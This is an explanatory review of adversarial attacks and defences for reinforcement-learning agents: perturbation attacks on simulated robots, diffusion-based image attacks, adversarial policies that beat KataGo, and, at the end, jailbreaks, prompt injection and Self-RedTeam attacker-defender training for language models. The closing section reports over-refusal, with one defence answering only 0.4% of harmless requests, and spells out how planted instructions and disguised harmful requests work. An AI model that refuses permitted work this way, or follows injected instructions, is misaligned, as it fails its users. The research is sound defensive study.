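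| Robot | WocaR-RL, standard attack | WocaR-RL, gradual attack | GRAD, standard attack | GRAD, gradual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,570 | 2,298 | 2,899 | 2,867 |
| Walker2D | 2,715 | 2,562 | 3,108 | 2,945 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,225 | 4,136 | 4,447 | 4,526 |
| Ant | 3,145 | 3,046 | 3,397 | 3,519 |
| Humanoid | 2,236 | 1,974 | 2,787 | 2,864 |

GRAD did better than the other methods on every robot, with the largest gain, 45%, on Humanoid under gradual attacks. Without an attack, its returns were similar to theirs. GRAD also did better when the adversary could choose at each step whether to falsify the readings or alter the action. Its agents also withstood abrupt disturbances, although they had trained only with gradual ones.

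In the WocaR-RL columns, gradual attacks did more damage than standard attacks on all five robots. Every gradual attack also satisfies the standard limit, so a perfect search for standard attacks would have done at least as much damage. The standard search must have missed these attacks, probably because it had too many options to explore. In a further test with different values of $\bar\epsilon$, attacks on WocaR-RL were most damaging at 0.02 and became weaker as the limit was relaxed. GRAD's results therefore partly reflect better attacks found inside the old set, and the extra limit helped with the search as well as making the disturbances more realistic.

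### A set that is too narrow

For agents that see through a camera, researchers usually limit how far an adversary may change each pixel. A typical large limit is 15/255, or about 6% of the brightness range. Changes within this limit can cover a street scene in visible noise but leave the pedestrians where they are. Removing one pedestrian alters only a small part of the image, but changes those pixels by far more than 6%.

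Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, built an attack called SHIFT that makes changes of this kind. It uses a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. The attack works as follows:

1. Before the attack, the model learns from ordinary play to generate the next image from the last four images and actions.
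2. During the attack, the agent's own critic steers the generation towards images that make the agent choose an action with a low value in the true state.
3. A second network, trained to reproduce normal images, steers the result away from anything that looks unnatural.

The attacker needs the agent's policy and critic, as well as the true state in real time. It also needs a separate diffusion model for each environment, but can use the same model against different agents.

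One version, SHIFT-O, continues from the true history. In a driving simulator, it removed the pedestrians and bicycles from a crossing and left the rest of the scene in place. The other version, SHIFT-I, continues from the false images the agent has already seen, so it can build a consistent imaginary drive in which the car has already passed the crossing.

In the Atari game Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, an ordinary agent scores 34 without an attack. The table shows how several attacks affected an agent protected by DP-DQN, a defence that cleans up the images with its own diffusion model. Similarity is a standard index that equals 1 for identical images.

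| Attack | Score | Similarity to the true image |
|---|---|---|
| PA-AD, budget 1/255 | 30.8 | 0.996 |
| PA-AD, budget 15/255 | 29.0 | 0.589 |
| Rotating the image by 1 degree | 27.2 | 0.824 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 0.999 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 0.990 |

By this measure, SHIFT-O, which the pixel budget had excluded, changed the picture less than the smallest PA-AD attack, yet it did more damage than any PA-AD or rotation attack. In Pong, SHIFT reduced WocaR-RL's score from the maximum of 21 to the minimum of −21, even when it altered only a quarter of the images. Sun and colleagues did not test GRAD, which they think requires too much computation for agents that take images as input.

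SHIFT has weaknesses that a defender could exploit. When SHIFT-O makes a pedestrian vanish, the new image may not be consistent with the previous ones. SHIFT-I keeps its images consistent with each other, but a single true image, perhaps from a camera the attacker cannot reach, would reveal the attack. Sun and colleagues argue that existing attacks achieve at most two of three aims: changing what the scene means, fitting what the agent has already seen, and staying close to the true scene.

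A useful set of permitted attacks has to leave the agent some information that the attacker cannot falsify. If developers permitted every plausible image in training, the attacker could always show a convincing empty road. The agent would then get no information about pedestrians from the camera, and the max-min policy for a car might be never to drive.

### Choosing among several policies

If the developers can't say how strong the attacker will be, they can give the agent several policies and let it find out during deployment which one works. Suppose the walker has four gaits with these invented returns:

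| Gait | No attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 10 |
| Balanced | 85 | 45 |
| Crouched | 55 | 55 |
| Stiff | 75 | 30 |

The max-min choice is the crouched gait, which gives up 45 points whenever nobody attacks. If the attacker attacks in 30% to 75% of episodes, the balanced gait is best on average. An agent that keeps the fast, balanced and crouched gaits can use whichever suits the attacker it meets.

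A policy is *dominated* if some mixture of other policies does at least as well against every permitted attacker. The stiff gait is dominated, so it is not worth keeping. Neither the fast nor the crouched gait beats it both with and without an attack, but an agent that picks one of those two at random for each episode averages 77.5 without an attack and 32.5 under attack.

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, developed a method called PROTECTED that builds a small set of non-dominated policies. With $k$ policies already in the set, it searches for a new policy $\pi$ and an adversary $\nu$ that together achieve

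$$\max_{\pi}\ \max_{\nu}\ \Big[J(\pi,\nu) - \max_{i \le k} J(\pi_i,\nu)\Big]$$

Here the adversary maximises how much a new policy could improve on the existing ones, rather than minimising the agent's return. If the set contains the fast and crouched gaits, the best adversary attacks in half of all episodes. Both existing gaits then average a return of 55 and the balanced gait averages 65, so the method adds the balanced gait.

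If an exact search finds no improvement larger than $\delta$, then for every permitted attacker, some policy in the set achieves a return within $\delta$ of the best possible return. But the set may have to be very large. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the attacker can either report the truth or swap two readings at each step. Each pattern of swaps requires a different policy, so a ten-step task needs at least 1,024 policies to get close to the best possible return against every pattern.

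During deployment, the agent chooses among its policies with a *bandit* algorithm. The name comes from slot machines: a gambler who plays one machine sees only what that machine pays, and has to find the best one by trying them. The algorithm, EXP3, works as follows:

1. Start with equal probabilities for all the policies.
2. Draw a policy, use it for one episode and observe the return.
3. Divide the return by the probability of having drawn that policy, and add the result to the policy's running total. The other totals stay the same.
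4. Make each policy's new probability proportional to $e^{\eta \times \text{total}}$, where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning, and go back to step 2.

The division in step 3 compensates for the agent trying some policies less often than others. If a policy with a probability of 0.2 earns 50, its total rises by 50/0.2 = 250. The agent picks that policy in one episode out of five on average, so the total rises by an average of 50 per episode.

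The guarantee concerns *regret*, the difference between what the agent earned and what the best single policy would have earned against the same attackers:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi,\nu_t) - J(\pi_t,\nu_t)\big]$$

With $K$ policies and episodes of $H$ steps, each worth at most 1 point, the expected regret per episode is at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K\log K}{T}} + \delta$$

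With five policies, the first term allows a loss of 20% of the highest possible return over the first 800 episodes, and reducing that to 5% takes about 13,000 episodes. This works only if the number of policies is small. Liu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can learn quickly enough to guarantee low regret against all possible policies. In their example, the attacker always shows the agent the same false reading, and the agent earns a reward only if it makes the right choice at every step. With two choices at each of 20 steps, the agent has more than a million sequences to try.

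The experiments used five policies per robot and the strongest of 108 adversaries trained with different settings.

| Robot | WocaR-RL, no attack | PROTECTED, no attack | WocaR-RL, PA-AD | PROTECTED, PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 3,652 | 2,579 | 2,896 |
| Walker2D | 4,156 | 6,319 | 2,722 | 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 | 7,095 | 4,269 | 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 | 5,769 | 3,164 | 4,312 |

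PROTECTED won every comparison in the table except HalfCheetah under the older learned attack, where WocaR-RL did slightly better. Three policies were enough to beat the earlier methods under PA-AD. The agent found its best policy within 800 episodes, much sooner than the formula guarantees.

The large gain on Walker2D may have little to do with adaptation. PROTECTED's agent lost less than a tenth of its return under PA-AD, so at least one of its policies must be very good on its own. Training took about twice as long as for the earlier methods, and each new policy started from the previous one, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. Comparing the agent with the best single policy in its set would help separate the two effects.

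### Inferring the attacker during play

An agent that needs hundreds of episodes to adapt is of little use against an attack that lasts only one episode. *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) trains agents that adapt within an episode. The agents work as a team, and an attacker may have taken over one of them. The others do not know which one it is or what the attacker wants, and the attacker may not be trying to do as much harm as possible.

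Their method, BATPAL, sorts adversaries by how much damage they do to a reference team trained without any. If $V_{\max}$ is that team's normal return, $V_{\min}$ its return with the worst possible saboteur, and $V_\rho$ its return with saboteur $\rho$, then the *severity* of $\rho$ is

$$\eta_\rho = \frac{V_{\max} - V_\rho}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}$$

Suppose the reference team earns a return of 100 normally and 20 with the worst saboteur. A saboteur who reduces the team's return to 70 has a severity of 30/80, or 0.375. If severity is divided into four equal levels, this saboteur is in level 2.

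At each level, BATPAL trains the adversary that does the most harm to the current team while keeping its harm to the reference team within that level. This keeps the adversaries different from one another, which random seeds alone may not do. Kazari and Dán proved that if two adversaries cause very different losses to the same team, their behaviour must differ by at least a certain amount.

The team members learn at the same time as the adversaries. Each has a second network with memory, which uses the game so far to estimate the probability that a particular teammate is a saboteur of a particular severity. The policy receives this estimate, called a *belief*, along with its usual observations. The team adapts during deployment without changing any network's weights, so it can respond as soon as its beliefs change.

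The researchers tested teams in several games, including StarCraft II battles with five units on the agents' side. The table shows win rates in one of these battles. Only the team in the last row had trained against these three attackers. The first attacker tries to minimise the team's reward. The other two also try to avoid detection, the third more than the second.

| Training | No attack | Most harmful | Harder to detect | Hardest to detect |
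|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 0% | 10% | 38% |
| Population of adversaries (RAP) | 94% | 20% | 21% | 74% |
| One adversary, two learning speeds | 98% | 22% | 12% | 57% |
| BATPAL | 98% | 72% | 52% | 71% |
| Trained for this attacker and told its type | 100% | 75% | 83% | 90% |

BATPAL came close to the results in the last row against the most harmful attacker but fell well behind them against the two attackers that tried to avoid detection. Against the mildest adversary from its own training, BATPAL won 66% of battles, while the team trained at two speeds won 84%.

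Without the belief network, the team's win rate in this battle against the most harmful attacker fell from 72% to 33%. Even a team that received the true severity level instead of an estimate won only 34% of the time. Kazari and Dán explain that the level describes how much harm an attacker does, not how it attacks, so knowing the true level can mislead a team that meets an unfamiliar attack. A team trained against four ready-made adversaries won 42% of the time. These differences were all much smaller in a simpler game in which agents spread out to cover targets.

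The tests show how the teams coped with unfamiliar attackers. But Kazari and Dán do not report training a new attacker against each finished team, so BATPAL's true worst case may be lower.

### Attackers that change or pretend

To adapt, PROTECTED has to observe its return after each episode. This is easy in a simulator but can be difficult in deployment, where a driverless car, for example, receives no score at the end of a journey. An attacker may also be able to corrupt the feedback. If the walker calculates its reward from its own speed sensor, an attacker who controls that sensor can make a bad policy look good.

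It also takes time. For the walker, 800 full episodes last almost two hours, and a real robot may not survive that many falls.

An attacker can exploit the delay by waiting before it attacks. Suppose the walker uses EXP3 with the fast, balanced and crouched gaits, and nobody attacks for 1,000 episodes. By then, the running totals average about 100,000 for the fast gait and 85,000 for the balanced one. If a strong attack then begins, the fast gait's total grows by 10 per episode and the balanced gait's by 45, so the balanced gait needs about 430 episodes to catch up. Until then, the agent mostly uses the fast gait, which earns 10 points per episode.

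The regret guarantee does not prevent this. If the attack lasts for 1,000 episodes, the agent earns about 130,000 points, almost exactly what it would have earned by using the balanced gait throughout. Its regret is close to zero even though it performed terribly for 430 episodes. A developer who cares about each crash needs a limit on losses in every episode, not just on the total.

Liu and colleagues tested attackers that switched PA-AD on and off, either at regular intervals of 100 to 1,000 episodes or at random. PROTECTED's average reward on Ant stayed above that of WocaR-RL and PA-ATLA throughout. But these attackers did not watch the agent and wait until it had become easier to attack. Liu and colleagues also describe attacking an adaptive agent by looking for one disturbance that harms all its policies at once. That method assumes the attacker never changes its strategy, so it would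 not discover the strategy of waiting.

BATPAL's saboteurs keep the same aim throughout an episode, but their behaviour can change. A saboteur that cooperates until the others trust it is another policy with its own severity, so training could in principle find one. Kazari and Dán did not test for this specifically.

An adaptive agent is still a fixed program if its rule for adapting never changes. An attacker can treat the agent's current beliefs or running totals as part of the environment and train against the whole system. This takes more training than attacking a single policy, because one attempt may last hundreds of episodes, but the earlier argument about frozen agents still applies.

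Adapting can make an agent easier to beat. In *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition* (2022), an agent adapted to an opponent that was exploiting it and became more vulnerable to a second opponent trained to exploit the adapting agent. This happened even when the agent could train directly against the first opponent instead of estimating its strategy. To stop the agent from specialising too much, the paper keeps the estimated opponent close to a mixture of opponents from earlier training.

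*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) suggests another compromise, in which the agent prepares for opponents whose strategies differ slightly from its estimate. Assuming the opponent will never change can leave the agent with an outdated model, while preparing for an opponent who perfectly counters its every move may be too cautious. The compromise helps with small errors in the estimate, but not with an opponent who has been pretending to play a different strategy.

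When an agent relies on a learned model of its opponent, its possible losses depend on the model's accuracy. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* removes this dependence. Its agent builds a cautious model from the evidence so far, works out a response, and certifies the most that response could lose before using it. Even if the opponent has been pretending, the agent can lose no more than the certified amount, provided the opponent makes only moves the game allows.

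## Testing a defence with adversaries trained afterwards

Few large agents come with a certificate, so developers usually have to find out by experiment how much a future adversary could gain. The experiment should follow the order of events after deployment:

1. Freeze the agent, along with anything else that affects its decisions, such as a filter or the amount of search it does before each move.
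2. Train several fresh adversaries against it from separate starts, without giving them the adversaries or earlier versions of the agent from its training.
3. Record how often each adversary wins as its training goes on, and report the win rate together with the compute spent.
4. Run the same attack on an undefended agent. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the defended agent is no evidence of robustness.

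The best adversary found, $\hat\nu$, gives a lower bound on exploitability:

$$\operatorname{Expl}(\pi) \ \ge\ v - J(\pi,\hat\nu)$$

In a board game where the players take each colour equally often and score 1 point for a win and 0 for a loss, the value $v$ is 0.5. An adversary that wins 81% of its games leaves the agent with an average score of 0.19, so the agent's exploitability is at least 0.31. An adversary that wins 40% gives a bound below zero, which is uninformative. That adversary may still expose a serious weakness if it is otherwise a poor player, because then it cannot be winning through ordinary good play.

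A failed attack does not put an upper limit on how exploitable a defence is, because the adversary may have got stuck on a poor strategy. Researchers have faced this problem repeatedly in the board game Go, where they have trained new adversaries to attack several generations of defences.

### Three measures of robustness

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) judge a Go program by three measures, which they think also suit other agents.

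The definition of *human robustness* assumes an observer who knows everything about the game and can hand any of the program's decisions to a human of ordinary skill. The program is human-robust if no such handover would consistently and intentionally lead to a substantially better result. The observer chooses the moment, so the human doesn't have to predict the program's blunders, but the human gets no hint about the right move. The definition applies to a stated set of opponents, because otherwise an opponent built to resign whenever a human took over would make every program fail.

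*Training-compute robustness* is the least compute needed to train an adversary that beats the agent at a chosen rate. The adversary may use no more compute per move than the agent does. For a win rate of 50%, this is at most the compute used to train the agent, because an attacker could repeat that training and get an equally strong player. It is zero if the attacker has the agent's weights, because a copy of the agent wins half its games against the original. Experiments can only give an upper limit, because someone may find an attack that needs less compute.

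*Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly the agent's win rate against an adversary rises as the agent does more search. Tseng and colleagues compare this with the agent's results against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. If the agent needs more search to beat the adversary than to beat its copy, it is bad at correcting its own mistakes.

### The cyclic attack

Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and when the opponent fills the last one, the whole group comes off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

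KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program when the attacks began, combines a neural network with search. The network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning, and the search plays out possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that a KataGo network from December 2023 needed only 64 visits to play above the highest rating any human has reached.

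*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* trained adversaries against a frozen KataGo. The adversaries could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Each adversary started with random weights, trained first against older and weaker versions of KataGo, and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

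Training the first adversary took the equivalent of 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. It beat KataGo without search in almost every game by tricking it into passing. When the adversary passed too, the game ended with the adversary ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, repeated the attack, and found a much more serious weakness.

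The new adversary builds a small group that KataGo surrounds. KataGo's surrounding stones join into a ring, while the adversary surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside it, but it treats the ring as safe and plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the whole ring in a single move. The adversary won 97% of games at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million.

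The adversary otherwise plays terribly and loses to amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo in a normal game. Human experts have also learned its strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

The misjudgement was known before anyone trained an adversary to exploit it. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer, posting as lightvector, recalled testing other Go programs when the weakness was first noticed in 2020 or 2021 and finding the same errors in all of them.

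### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began running 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions that contained rings. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players sent in more examples. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, a network from May 2023 beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games even without search.

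But when the researchers continued training the adversary against this network, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then attacked the December 2023 network, which had received over twice as much of this defensive training. One adversary won 65% of games at the same number of visits with a new version of the cyclic attack.

Another adversary, trained from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, found a different one called the "gift" attack. KataGo gives up two stones in an exchange where a player can normally capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, after training with 6% as much compute as KataGo.

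KataGo's developer examined the gift attack in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research. In these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same when he changed the repetition rule. The rule almost never affects the right move, and similar shapes are usually harmless, so he suspects that the network overgeneralised from ordinary games. Search corrects this error fairly easily, because its consequences appear within two or three moves.

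In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both new attacks to its training. By May, the gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it against the May 2024 network. It learned to build a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536 visits.

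This extra training took 293 GPU-days, about 0.7% of the compute used to train KataGo by then. The adversary's total compute was 9% of KataGo's, including the earlier training it built on. An attacker who can start from a published adversary needs only the compute for the extra training.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method needs people to recognise an attack and write down positions from it. Tseng and colleagues also tried iterated adversarial training, in which the defender simply plays against the adversary. They began with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary, then repeated two steps:

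1. Train the defender until its win rate against the latest adversary levels off. The defender plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that adversary and the rest against itself, so that it doesn't forget how to play normal Go.
2. Train the adversary against the new defender until it wins most games at a chosen search level or reaches its compute limit.

After nine rounds, they tested the final defender against the ninth adversary, which it had never trained against, and against two fresh adversaries.

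Each defender soon beat the adversary it was training against in over 95% of games at 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100%. The defenders also kept beating the older adversaries, probably because their training data still contained games from all the earlier rounds. The controllers in the wind farm arms race, by contrast, trained only against the newest adversary.

A new adversary could still beat the final defender. The ninth adversary won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, with 26% as much compute as the defender. One of the fresh adversaries started from the same early checkpoint as the gift adversary and was not trained against the first eight defenders. It won 81% of games at 512 visits with less than 5% of the defender's compute, using another version of the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues call it the atari adversary, after the Go term for stones that the opponent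 can capture on the next move. It leaves many of its own stones in atari. KataGo could save its ring by capturing some of them, but it protects a link in the ring instead and loses the whole ring.

The adversary had 600 visits per move in these games, slightly more than the defender's 512. The difference hardly explains its success, since it still won 13% of games with no search.

The defender's total of 28,296 GPU-days includes the 21,681 already used to train KataGo to play Go. The other 6,615 went to the original adversary, the first eight adversaries trained after it and all nine rounds of training for the defender. The atari adversary took 1,401 GPU-days to train, which is about 5% of the defender's total but 21% of the 6,615 used for the defence effort.

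Most of the compute used to build the defence went into training adversaries, which took 5,114 GPU-days over the nine rounds, compared with 282 for training the defenders. Finding a new attack to train on therefore takes much more compute than learning to resist a known one.

### Adversaries that get stuck

The ninth adversary beat all the earlier defenders, even at high levels of search, including some that had looked robust. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries had done poorly against their own defenders at 16 visits or more, so a developer who stopped at one of those rounds could have announced a successful defence. Tseng and colleagues think these three adversaries had probably kept refining the first attack that worked a little. Two of them also had relatively short training runs.

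If one training run in three gets stuck, a single failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. Three runs would all get stuck about 4% of the time if they were independent. Runs are seldom independent, because researchers often reuse the same settings and starting points.

An adversary can also get stuck for mundane reasons. The gift adversary learned to drag out games with repeated captures until they hit the move limit, where the program scored the unfinished position. Such games made up 59% of the total by the time the researchers started counting them as losses. That change lowered the share to 22%, and making the penalty worse than a loss eliminated them. The adversary discovered the gift attack only after this problem had appeared, so if the researchers had given up earlier, they would have missed a weakness that let an adversary win nine games in ten.

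An adversary's progress during training is a poor guide to whether it will improve later. The original cyclic adversary improved little for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked even against high levels of search. The atari adversary improved steadily and then levelled off. A developer can't tell from its training curve whether it had reached its limit or was about to make a similar jump.

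The compute needed for an attack also depends on luck. The cyclic adversary trained mainly against KataGo networks leading up to December 2023 received 1,098 GPU-days of extra training and won 27% of games against the December network at 65,536 visits. The one that built oblong rings received 293 GPU-days, all against the May 2024 network, but won 35% against the December network. A developer who had run only the first attack would have overestimated the compute needed to beat the December network.

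### Changing the network

The type of network was one possible explanation for the weakness. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs used *convolutional* networks, whose layers mostly combine information from neighbouring points. Such a network might learn to evaluate a group by its local shape and fail to detect that a large group loops back on itself. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that he had given KataGo simple ways to combine information from the whole board within a single layer. This made it much stronger but did not prevent the cyclic attack.

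Tseng and colleagues tested the explanation by training a Go program with a *vision transformer*, a network that can relate any part of the board to any other at every layer. The program learned entirely from its own games, and training took 563 GPU-days. With 32,768 visits, it played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals.

The original adversary had never played this transformer, but it still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. As the transformer's own training went on, it became stronger at normal Go but more vulnerable to the original adversary, so a lack of skill alone does not explain its losses. A small convolutional network trained for comparison showed the same pattern.

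Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got a more favourable result from a network that alternates between convolutional and transformer layers. They took openings that already contained a ring from 24 old games between the cyclic adversary and KataGo, and played each opening 30 times. The adversary won 70% of games against a purely convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. The mixed network clearly evaluates these rings more accurately, but they did not train a new adversary against it. KataGo's later networks had also done well against old adversaries before losing to new ones.

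KataGo has since moved to transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that the networks released in 2026 give significantly stronger analysis at about the same speed, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights. They are clearly strong in ordinary play. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes a 2026 match in which the world's strongest professional received a two-stone handicap and a time advantage to give both sides a roughly equal chance. There appears to be no published test of the transformer networks against a newly trained adversary.

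### What the defences gained

The table gives the adversaries' win rates at three levels of search. Compute is the adversary's total compute as a share of the defended agent's. Dashes mark combinations that Tseng and colleagues do not report as headline results.

| Defence | Adversary | Compute | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic | 10% | – | 97% | – |
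| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | New cyclic | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Oblong ring | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Atari | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Nine rounds | Second fresh adversary | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 467% | – | – | 78% |

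The nine rounds made the agent considerably harder to beat at high search. The original adversary's success against the undefended KataGo carried over rapidly from low search to high, but both fresh adversaries stalled against the final defender and won at most 5% of games at 4,096 visits. Attacking at higher search also takes more compute because each practice game takes longer. For the atari adversary, moving from 256 to 1,024 visits took slightly more than four times the compute.

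There was little improvement at low search. The atari adversary won over 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, less than the original adversary took to learn to beat the undefended network. A developer who can run 4,096 visits for every move might consider the defence useful against attackers with small budgets. The ninth adversary's results show that a stronger attack exists at 4,096 visits, although finding it took over 7,000 GPU-days in total.

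The defence also weakened the agent's normal play. The original KataGo network, which used no adversarial strategy, won 66% of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits. By the formula above, the defender's exploitability is therefore at least 0.16 if the players took each colour equally often. The defender was still far stronger than any human.

None of the defended programs was human-robust. Amateurs can defend against the cyclic attacks almost every time by capturing the stones inside the ring, and against the gift attack by not offering the gift. The results for inference compute were mixed. With more search, the defenders overcame the gift and atari adversaries fairly efficiently, but they needed more search to beat their strongest adversaries than to beat copies of themselves.

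The transformer's 467% figure is a misleading measure of its robustness, because most of that compute went into the original attack on a different program. The additional training took less compute than the transformer's own training.

### Why the weakness keeps coming back

With convolutional networks ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. The program plays only against an opponent with the same strength and the same way of judging positions. If neither side evaluates rings correctly, neither is likely to build one, and training can settle into a local equilibrium where the error never causes a loss.

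Wu puts more emphasis on the number of different cases. Rings rarely appear in self-play, so the network misjudges them by applying rules that work for ordinary groups. Rings also vary in size, in the empty points they enclose, in how solidly their stones connect and in whether the stones inside can survive, and each combination may need different moves. In his comment on *Beyond the Board*, he suggests that an adversary finds one or two of these flaws more or less arbitrarily. Once it is winning, training puts little pressure on it to find others.

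The two explanations are compatible, and the second shows why nine rounds were not enough. All nine adversaries used the cyclic attack, but with different stones inside the ring. A human would see these as minor variations on one idea, but each seems to have given the defender something new to learn. If rings differed in only ten yes-or-no features and a defender had to learn each combination separately, there would be 1,024 kinds to learn. At the average compute per attack in the nine rounds, finding them all would take about 27 times the compute used to train the 2022 network. The defenders probably generalise better than this, but nine examples could still leave out many kinds of ring.

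More examples help. In the Go Magic interview, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because an unusual combination that the network misjudges can always turn up. This matters much less to someone reviewing ordinary games than to someone facing an adversary, because the adversary will look for those combinations.

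Tseng and colleagues suggest three possible improvements. More efficient attack methods would let developers train against many more adversaries. Methods that maintain a population of strategies, such as PSRO, might discover rings during training and learn to handle them. A program could also keep updating while attackers try to learn its weaknesses, which changes the threat model because the attackers would no longer face a frozen agent. Tseng and colleagues did not test any of these on KataGo.

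### Is Go an easy case?

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because they expected it to favour the defender. Go programs are far better than any human, the adversary can make only legal moves, and the game is zero-sum, so playing well and resisting attacks should be the same goal. They also knew which attack to prepare for. They argue that if defences fail under these conditions, robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in more open-ended tasks.

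That argument is persuasive about skill, since KataGo plays far better than humans but still made a mistake that amateurs avoid, and the transformer became more vulnerable as it improved. It is less persuasive about the size of the problem, because Go has around $10^{172}$ possible positions, the adversary chooses half the moves, and a single blunder late in a long game can lose everything. A robot that can recover from a stumble has an easier task in that last respect. The adversaries could also query KataGo's network without limit, which the operator of a private system could prevent.

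Board size strongly affects whether an adversary's attack works. The gift adversary and the ninth adversary from the iterated training could use their characteristic attacks only on boards of at least 11 by 11, and the atari adversary needed at least 15 by 15. On an 8-by-8 board, KataGo can find most of the best opening lines, so an adversary has few mistakes to exploit. Tseng and colleagues advise against studying defences on such small boards, because agents in complicated real tasks are unlikely to come that close to perfect play.

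## Training language model attackers and defenders together

The two-player game carries over fairly directly from Go to language models. The attacker writes text, the defender reads it and responds, and a program or another model scores the result. Either side can then learn by reinforcement learning, with the score as its reward. But while the rules of Go determine who has won, here developers have to decide what counts as a win, and their choice affects what both sides learn.

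### Attacks made of text

A *jailbreak* is a prompt meant to get past a model's restrictions, and the defender succeeds against it by refusing or giving a safe answer. A *prompt injection* gives the model instructions that conflict with those it should follow. These may come directly from a user who tries to override the developer's rules, or indirectly through material the model reads while it works, such as an email. Defending against a prompt injection takes more than refusing. If a user asks for a summary of an email that contains planted instructions, the defender should ignore them and still write the summary.

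A model that refused every request would resist every jailbreak but be useless. *Over-refusal* is the refusal of harmless requests, often because they look like harmful ones. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, tested an earlier defence, LLM-LAT, on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The defence almost eliminated harmful answers, but on a set of harmless requests designed to look suspicious, the share that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

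A threat model for robots usually limits the size of a disturbance, while one for text more often limits where the attacker may write. For example, the attacker might control one search result or the body of one email, but not the user's message.

Developers have often trained models on fixed collections of attacks. In 2025, researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and broke many defences that had looked strong on fixed test sets. Training an attacker together with the defender is meant to prepare the defender for attackers who adapt.

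### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses a single language model as both attacker and defender. A round works as follows:

1. The program draws a seed request from a collection of 26,000. Half are harmful, and half are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.
2. The model receives the attacker's instructions and rewrites the seed. It should disguise a harmful request, or make a harmless one look suspicious while keeping it harmless.
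3. The same model receives the defender's instructions and answers the rewritten request without seeing the seed.
4. A separate judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the response was a refusal.
5. The program turns these labels into rewards for the two roles and updates the shared network.

The defender's reward has two parts. It gains or loses points depending on whether its response was harmless, and again depending on whether it was right to refuse or answer. The attacker receives the opposite. If each part is worth 1 point, the rewards are:

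| Request | Response | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | 2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | 2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | 0 | 0 |

If half the requests are harmful, a defender that refuses everything averages 1 point, while one that always responds correctly averages 2. The attacker could change that proportion by turning every seed into a harmful request, so it earns an extra reward when the judge gives the rewritten request the same label as the seed.

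The attacker and defender both write private reasoning before their public text, and the program passes only the public text to the other side. The attacker can therefore plan how to disguise a request without revealing the plan, and the defender can work out what the request is for.

A shared model receives opposite rewards as attacker and defender. To keep these signals apart, the program trains on the difference between each reward and the average for that role. Liu and colleagues found this separation critical. The program also penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

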